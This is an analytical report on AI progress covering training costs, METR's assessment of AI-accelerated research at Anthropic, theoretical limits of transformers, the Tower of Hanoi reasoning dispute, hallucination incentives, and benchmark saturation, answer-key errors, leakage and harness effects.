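If compute grows fivefold a year and hardware gets cheaper as fast as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the cost of a frontier training run grows about 3.6-fold a year. It would rise from an estimated $500 million now to $6.4 billion after two years and $81 billion after four.

So far revenue has grown at a similar rate or faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth speeds up even if neither company's does. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing so fast once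 it earns most of the revenue.

By November, there were signs that growth in AI spending had slowed. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that spending barely grew in August and September even as usage rose. Two months of data can't establish a trend, but falling prices would produce this pattern. Linford also reports an Epoch AI finding that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or nearly thirteenfold a year, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

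At that rate, a company that keeps selling the same level of ability has to sell about 13 times as much each year to earn the same revenue, so it depends on customers wanting the newer, more expensive models.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. A run on 200,000 such chips would use about 1% of that. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and total capacity grows 3.3-fold, a single run's share would grow by about half each year and reach 10% in between five and six years. Most capacity belongs to other companies or is used to serve users, so developers would run short of chips well before a single run needed all of it. They could delay the shortage for a while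 by training for longer.

Electrical power is harder to scale up. AI data centres' power capacity more than doubled during 2025, from 13.5 to 29.6 gigawatts, which is close to New York state's peak demand. Three more years of growth at that rate would take it past 300 gigawatts. More efficient chips help only a little, because computation per watt has improved by about 26% a year, or tenfold in a decade.

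Politics may also limit construction. According to Linford, Senator Bernie Sanders and newly elected Democrats called for a national moratorium on data centres after the November 2026 US elections.

### Can AI-assisted research make up for falling returns?

If AI systems speed up research on algorithms and data, developers could maintain the pace of progress with slower growth in compute, or progress faster with the same growth. Reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled seemed to show this happening. They were based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

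METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores and compute data and held about 15 interviews. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the finding that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

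Anthropic's best score in Epoch AI's public data rose 20.4 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It rose another 15.6 points by the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 22 a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. The record across all companies rose about 15 points a year in the first period and 18 in the second, which is 1.2 times as fast. Each score has an error of about three points, so these ratios are imprecise, but Anthropic's progress clearly sped up more than that of the frontier as a whole.

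METR found a similar difference. Its estimate of the acceleration was 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Part of the difference may also come from Anthropic catching up, since its best model went from about three ECI points behind OpenAI's in September 2025 to slightly ahead in June 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on choices in the analysis.

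Outsiders can't repeat METR's calculation, because it includes models Anthropic has not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic estimated 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes the newer models.

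METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, everything else must have improved much faster than before. Suppose compute had been growing fivefold a year and better algorithms had been multiplying that by three, for a combined factor of 15. To double the pace with the same growth in compute, the combined factor would have to rise to 15², or 225, and the factor from algorithms would have to rise from 3 to 45. Such a huge change in one year may mean that counting only compute and algorithms leaves out too much, such as the tasks used for RL. It could also mean that the benchmark gains overstate the improvement.

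METR gives reasons to suspect the latter, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research but calls this figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

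The employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers this very weak evidence and had already found such estimates "quite unreliable" among software developers (METR, 2026). However, METR's experiments have their own bias, because they may leave out the developers and tasks that gain most from AI. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

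Large gains for individuals can produce a much smaller gain for the company. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. Even if AI did its part instantly, the work would go only 2.2 times as fast. Waiting for experiments to run could be one of the unchanged parts, and shortening it would then require more compute.

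METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this assessment, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. METR's estimate of the doubling is a serious one, but for now nobody else can verify it or the bottleneck assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the removal makes the work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

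Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September before METR's assessment came out, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam also argues that progress gets harder as it goes on, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

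The two positions are easier to compare in a simple model where each gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain r times as large. The gains add up to 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is less than one. At r = 1, the process sustains itself without any growth in other inputs. If the feedback is five to ten times too weak for that, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI raises total progress by only 11% to 25%. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it multiplies the pace by about 1.8, so r is about 0.44.

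METR's estimate implies much stronger feedback than Naam's, though still less than half of what a self-sustaining process would need. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout and r could change, rising if AI took over more of the research and falling if the remaining improvements became harder to find.

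## Are there tasks that no larger transformer could do?

Shortages of money, chips or text limit how far developers can scale, but a limit of the architecture would remain even without these shortages. The evidence for such limits comes from mathematical proofs, from puzzles that models fail once the puzzles get large enough, and from benchmark scores that stay flat as models grow.

### What a model can't compute in a single pass

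*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that single-pass transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. This class contains problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. One example is checking whether most of a million voters said yes, because a single "majority" gate can take in all the votes at once. Transformers are limited to this class because every layer updates all the tokens at once.

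Working out whether a list of facts and if-then rules leads to a given conclusion probably lies outside TC⁰. If each rule has only one condition, a solver can combine "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C". Each round of combining halves the length of a chain of rules, so ten rounds are enough for a chain of 1,000. The number of rounds grows so slowly with the chain's length that a model with dozens of layers could in principle follow very long chains. With two conditions per rule, as in "if A and B then C", combining rules makes the lists of conditions longer and longer. Nobody knows a shortcut that always works for such rules, so a solver may have to derive the facts one after another. Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems probably outside TC⁰ also includes planning a sequence of actions and checking whether a sentence fits an arbitrary grammar.

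The limit no longer holds once a model writes out its steps and reads them back. In the if-then example, the model can derive one fact, add it to the text and use it in the next pass. Each pass then only has to find a rule whose conditions are all in the text, which is easy to do in parallel. A conclusion that takes 1,000 derivations needs about 1,000 written facts, so longer derivations require more test-time compute.

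Tools help in a similar way, because a model can write a short program and leave the sequential work to an ordinary computer. External memory can also help architectures other than the transformer. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) tested state space models such as Mamba, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. With a memory tool, these models solved logical graphs of 1,000 nodes, far larger than those in their training. They extrapolated much less well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution grows exponentially with the number of disks.

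Even for single-pass answers, the proof establishes little about any particular question. It applies to inputs that are "large enough" but doesn't specify the length at which failure begins. It also concerns exact solutions, so a model that answers 99.9% of cases correctly does not contradict it. For any given transformer, some inputs are too long, but a deeper one might handle them.

Increasing numerical precision is a less promising way to escape the TC⁰ bound. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what is practical. Real transformers use a fixed number of bits, which restricts them further.

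Switching to another architecture may not help either. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. Parallelism also makes training on many thousands of chips practical, so a design that escaped these limits might be much harder to scale.

Current models may use far less depth than they have. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the time horizons of models that answer without written reasoning, cites a January 2026 post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He found that recent models can link two or three facts without writing anything down, as in naming the capital of the country where a certain scientist was born. A network with dozens of layers seems to have room for longer chains, so training may limit these models more than depth does.

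### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Reasoning models write out their steps, so the single-pass limit does not apply to their final answers. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported that these models still fail once a puzzle gets large enough. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

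Shojaee's team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its standard model V3. The models made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored almost zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

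Two further results suggested that the failures came from more than a lack of effort or knowledge. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt told them exactly how to solve the puzzle.

However, much of the sudden drop could occur simply because the solution doubles in length. R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, in 18.2% of its attempts. If every move carries the same risk of error, that implies an accuracy of 99.3% per move. The table shows the success rates that this accuracy would produce with other numbers of disks.

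| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of an error-free solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

With nine disks, this hypothetical model would have a 43% chance of failing all 25 attempts. An experimenter could easily conclude that it had collapsed, even though it was just as accurate on each move as before.

A constant error rate per move can't explain all of these failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It solved the 31-move version almost every time, yet it went wrong after about four moves in an 11-move river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web, so models have seen few examples. If they are right, the river puzzle failures are due to the training data, not the architecture. The proofs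 about TC⁰ don't explain the Hanoi failures either, because the binary form of a move's number directly determines which disk to move.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, objected to the test. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, because under the rules a three-person boat cannot get six or more pairs across, yet models scored zero on them. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short when they could have continued. In a replication by someone else, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

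The output limit can't be the main cause. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before that. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. They have since removed the impossible river puzzles and the largest Hanoi puzzles, and their main result still holds. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on the Tower of Hanoi. None of them ran out of space, but Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 still reached the limit of their ability at roughly seven or eight disks.

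In Lawsen's most important test, models wrote a program instead of listing the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 solved the puzzle with 15 disks this way, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. Listing the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that solutions to such a famous puzzle are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can carry out the steps itself. This is a fair point about reasoning, but a model that can write and run the program is not limited to eight disks.

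Later work got past eight disks even without a program that solves the puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) completed the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, the rule for choosing a move and asked it for one move at a time. For each move, their software sampled several answers and accepted one only when it led the others by enough votes.

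Voting works because it makes rare errors much rarer. If a model gets 99% of moves right, its errors are independent and the winning answer must lead by four votes, a wrong move is chosen about once in 100 million moves. A run of a million moves then has about a 99% chance of being perfect. The software handled part of the task, and the model did not have to discover the strategy. But the result shows that the earlier failures came from unreliable execution, which extra test-time compute can fix.

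Asking for one move at a time also keeps earlier mistakes out of the model's input, which should help, since Sinha and colleagues found that models make more errors when shown their own. *LEAD* (2026) compares models given the whole history with models given only the current position, using the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. Newer models can also carry out longer procedures in a single turn. In Sinha's test, the number of additions GPT-5 managed in one turn was about twice the number of moves needed for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, although keeping a running total is simpler than tracking three pegs.

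### Scores that stay flat as models grow

A flat score across many model sizes is more direct evidence against scaling, but it covers only the models tested. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with between 70 million and 30 billion parameters. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed at 19% to 20% at every size, while the loss fell by 31%. But accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 2.4% to 31%.

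The questions had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. With 250 questions, chance moves a score by two or three points, and all the models answered the same questions, so scores of 20% are only weak evidence that they did worse than guessing. A model that always picks the same letter would also get a flat score, equal to the share of questions with that answer. Most likely these models had not learned enough to attempt the questions, in which case their flat scores don't show a limit on what larger models could do.

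The results also contain an unexplained conflict. In a second experiment, two of the same OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before they were modified. The scores are consistent with a test of only 16 questions, which would make them very imprecise.

Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and leaves open whether the cause lies in the architecture or in how these models were trained. Results from other transformers had already shown that the cause was training, since better training raised scores that a larger model alone had not. Chinchilla answered about two thirds of MMLU questions correctly in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues found large gains on much harder mathematics problems in models less than half the size of the largest OPT model tested.

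Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, using vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 26 models from five series, with language networks of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They also varied the size of the image for each question, which in some series changes how many tokens the model receives.

A question counted as stuck for a series of models if they answered it correctly in fewer than 20% of the combinations of model and image size. By this definition, 30.7% of all pairs of question and series were stuck. Even in the quarter of combinations with the most compute, 85% of the stuck pairs still had an accuracy below 20%.

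The share is smaller under stricter definitions. About 18% of questions were stuck in all five series, so in an average series, roughly four in ten stuck questions were not stuck in at least one other series. On many stuck questions, the probability of the right option changed with scale even though the models never answered correctly. It rose by more than five percentage points in 32% of cases and fell by more than that in 28%. When Zhao and colleagues also required the probability to stay almost constant, only 8% to 10% of pairs qualified.

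Even these questions may not reveal a limit of the architecture. The researchers used half of the combinations to identify the stuck questions, then tested the other half on them. Accuracy was 7% to 9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the models were usually choosing the same wrong answers. They may share a blind spot, but an error in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

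The researchers also fitted a version of the Chinchilla law that replaces training tokens with image tokens. Estimates of its floor, like those of the original law's irreducible loss, are often very uncertain. For the Qwen2.5-VL series on TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning, the 95% interval for the floor runs from 0.1% to 54%.

More importantly, the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first or zooming in on part of the image. In April 2025, OpenAI reported in *Thinking with Images* that o3, which can crop and enlarge an image while it reasons, scored 95.7% on V\* Bench, one of Zhao and colleagues' four benchmarks. In their tests, 17.6% of the pairs on that benchmark were stuck, so o3 must have solved many of the kinds of questions that scaling had not helped with.

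TreeBench was harder. The 2025 paper that introduced it reported a score of about 55% for o3, and in Zhao's tests 41% of its pairs were stuck. Zhao's study gives developers good reason not to rely only on larger networks and larger images, but it doesn't claim that the result extends to other architectures or to more compute than was tested.

### When the task or the training objective sets the limit

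Some tasks may remain beyond larger transformers, and beyond other architectures, because training does not provide the information a model would need. Encryption is an example. A computer that has the key can encrypt a message almost instantly. But if a model sees only messages and their encrypted versions, standard assumptions in cryptography imply that no practical amount of training will teach it, or any other efficient learner, to encrypt new ones.

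In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) uses this example in a broader argument that the quality of feedback determines how much scaling helps with a task. Zhao sorts tasks into five levels. In the lowest, no observation can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. In the second, the target moves as the model learns, as in ranking web pages while their owners adapt to the ranking. In the third, feedback is noisy. In the fourth, mistakes eventually show, but nothing ever confirms that a solution is right. In the highest, a program can immediately judge every answer, as in checking a formal proof.

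Code provides unusually good feedback. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can locate many errors precisely, and a function that works in one program often works in another. In pre-training, a model also learns from every token of a correct program, whereas reinforcement learning often gives it only a single pass or fail for the whole program, without locating the mistake. Zhao therefore expects reinforcement learning to work mainly when it starts from a well pre-trained model and has a reliable checker, which is how developers train today's reasoning models.

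The theory fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that depend on judgment. But companies have also put much money and effort into coding, which could produce the same difference. Another possible explanation is that code has more training data, but Zhao notes that ordinary language has even more. Zhao's predictions are inconsistent, which makes the theory harder to test. Zhao predicts in one place that scaling will bring steady progress in proving theorems, because a program can check each proof, but concludes elsewhere that these systems cannot prove theorems. Pachocki's account of OpenAI models solving open mathematical problems favours the first prediction.

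A limit caused by poor feedback may also disappear without any change to the network. Developers can give the model a clearer signal by writing tests for a program or building a proof checker.

Another supposed limit, the tendency to make false statements, does not depend on the transformer architecture. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why even a well-trained model will state some falsehoods. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pre-trained model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More text may help if it repeats the rare facts, but it also brings in new facts that appear only once.

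A model can still avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmark scoring discourages this. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being right.

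GPT-4.5's result on SimpleQA shows how much the scoring rule matters. The model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and 37.1% incorrectly, and declined only about 0.4%. Under the stricter rule, it would score 62.5 − 3 × 37.1, or about −49 points per 100 questions, while a model that declined every question would score zero. Training a model under that rule would probably make it guess less, with no change to its size or architecture.

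### Learning after training

People who think the transformer needs replacing often point to continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training ends. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. It can learn from its current text, but it loses what it learned once that text is gone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Notes can hold facts and instructions but are a poor substitute for practice.

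The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on new experience, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages what a network learned before. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo et al., 2023) found this in language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Larger models forgot more, perhaps because they performed better to begin with.

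However, *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found, mainly in experiments with image classifiers, that pre-trained networks forgot less as the networks and their pre-training datasets grew. The two studies used different tasks and models, so neither settles whether forgetting will increase or decrease in much larger language models.

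Developers can also work around the problem by giving a model longer texts to read, letting it search its own notes, or periodically retraining it on a mixture of old and new data. All of these methods work with existing transformers, though retraining is expensive and notes capture skills badly. A system might therefore learn a company's procedures from the company's files but improve at a craft only when its developer retrains it.

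The case that transformers' weakness at continual learning is a real shortcoming is stronger than the case that fixing it requires a new architecture. A transformer's design allows its weights to change after release in the same way they change during training. Ramasesh and colleagues also saw forgetting in ResNets, an older type of image network without attention, so replacing the transformer would not by itself remove the problem.

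## What does a near-perfect benchmark score show?

On most hard benchmarks, every model scores close to zero at first, then scores climb steeply over a few generations and level off near the top. Steady improvement would produce this whole pattern, even though the steep part looks like a breakthrough and the flat parts look like stagnation.

### Equal steps in ability, unequal steps in score

The logistic formula behind the ECI explains this pattern. Suppose a developer's models improve by 10 points per generation on an invented ability scale. The models take two tests, with difficulties of 50 and 80 and a slope of 0.15 each.

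| Ability | Score on the easier test | Gain in points | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1% | | 0.01% |
| 30 | 4.7% | 3.6 | 0.06% |
| 40 | 18.2% | 13.5 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 31.8 | 1.1% |
| 60 | 81.8% | 31.8 | 4.7% |
| 70 | 95.3% | 13.5 | 18.2% |
| 80 | 98.9% | 3.6 | 50.0% |

The last step in ability adds 3.6 points on the easier test and 31.8 on the harder one. A flattening score is therefore not evidence that ability has stopped growing, which is the main problem with Shukla's projection for MMLU-Pro. A steep rise also isn't evidence that progress is accelerating.

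On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same standard harness. The score rose by 7 points and then 55, but the odds of success (the score divided by its distance from 100%) rose about twentyfold both times. Under the logistic formula, the two steps in ability would be about equal, though the formula applies only loosely here because the score also depends on how few actions a model needs.

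Models with the same near-perfect score on one benchmark can score very differently on another. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ten entries from June to November 2026 that scored 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI. Two of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 35% and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The page doesn't list the harnesses used, and a difference between them may account for part of that gap.

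Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top scores are also too close to tell apart but better models may still raise them. The researchers measured how tightly the top five scores cluster on 60 text benchmarks with the index

S = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

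By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, though only four benchmarks did so.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers estimate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the top five models score between 88% and 92% on 400 questions. S is 0.84, which they class as high saturation, if the formula uses √400, or 20, questions, but 0.03, which they class as low, if it uses all 400. When they switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five, although their ranking barely changed. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so it would be high even if every top model scored around 20%.

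### The history of four hard tests

The table follows the best scores on four tests that their makers designed to be difficult for the models of the time.

| Test | Date | Best score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | Original problems |
| | Late 2025 | 13% | Original problems |
| | Early 2026 | 38% | Original problems |
| | September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected problems |
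| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 10% | At launch |
| | December 2025 | 37.6% | Single model, no added software |
| | July 2026 | 92.5% | |
| | November 2026 | 95.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% | Standard harness |
| | July 2026 | 30.2% | Standard harness |
| | September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| | September 2026 | 99.9% | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
| | November 2026 | 100% | Harness not stated |
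| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | At launch |
| | February 2026 | 40.4% | Text-only questions |
| | October 2026 | 61.4% | Tested by a different organisation |

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, each with an answer that a program can check. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the problem set with a corrected one, so scores on the old and new sets are results on different tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, which matches 40 of the 41 problems that remained private.

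The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, depended in December 2025 on what counted as an entry. ARC Prize reported 24% for the winner of its low-cost competition, 37.6% for the best single model and 54% for a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, and the best score rose only 3.3 points over the next four months.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Within six months, the record in the same harness had passed 60%.

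Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. It is the only one of the four benchmarks where the best models still score far below 100%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in October 2026, with 61.4%. HLE scores are hard to compare over time because people often mix results for the full test with results for the text-only questions, as Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes, and because some models had tools such as web search and others did not.

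### Wrong answers in the answer key

HLE's scores may also be lower than they should be. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check every question, compared the official answers with those of several AI models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many corrections changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores. Others fixed errors that do affect scores, such as incorrect molecular masses that left a chemistry question with no consistent solution.

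GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% on the original test to 43% on the corrected one. On the questions where Zhai's team had changed the wording or the answer, it rose from 14% to 52%. The overall gain is about a quarter of the gain on those questions, so they must make up about a quarter of the test. By this rough estimate, a model that knew everything might score only around 80% on the original HLE, so 61.4% is closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. Because the researchers used AI answers to find suspect questions, they may have missed errors that the models share.

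Epoch AI found similar errors in its own test. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final correction addressed errors in 42%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If a good answer to a faulty problem never earned credit, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 60% on the original Tier 4, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was nearly two thirds of the highest possible score.

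These errors also cast doubt on an apparent ceiling. Epoch AI's earlier *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined the results of over a hundred runs by different models and found that repeated attempts added few new solutions. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, no model could have scored much above 67%. The closeness of that figure to 70% may be partly a coincidence, since the models of the time also failed many sound problems, but errors in the benchmark caused at least part of the apparent limit.

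Such errors distort models' scores more than their ranking. The seven models in Zhai's main results kept the same order after the correction, except that it broke a tie. FrontierMath's rankings also stayed broadly similar while all the scores rose, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

### Leaked questions

A score can also be too high because the model saw the questions or their solutions during training. This is especially likely with coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its tasks from real problems in public software projects, where the official fixes are also public. A program grades the model's fix by running tests on it. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, found both faulty tests and leaked problems.

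Together, these two faults can make a high score a sign of memorization. Suppose the tests for 15% of a benchmark's tasks reject every fix except the official one. A model that solves all the tasks by its own reasoning would score about 85%, while one that has memorized the official fixes could score 100%. Any gain above 85% would then reflect better recall of those fixes rather than better programming.

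One way to check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions its developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer could not have seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems and their solutions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of the pattern leakage would have produced.

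Another check is to write new questions. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. Many flaws in the original test were old enough to appear in training data, so OpenAI built a version from more recent ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

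### The same model in two harnesses

The two September scores for ARC-AGI-3 in the table come from the same model run in two different harnesses, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

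OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Retaining the reasoning and condensing conversations raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted settings of this kind as fair because OpenAI didn't develop them for the test and anyone can use them.

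The Provider Adapter score is the better guide to what a customer can get from Astra, since the same features are available in OpenAI's products. Measuring how much Astra improved on its predecessor requires testing both models with the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison that spread in the press set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

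ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3. This means that people have solved every game, but a typical person may not solve them all efficiently. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games under the rules that apply to the models.

### Why new tests start low

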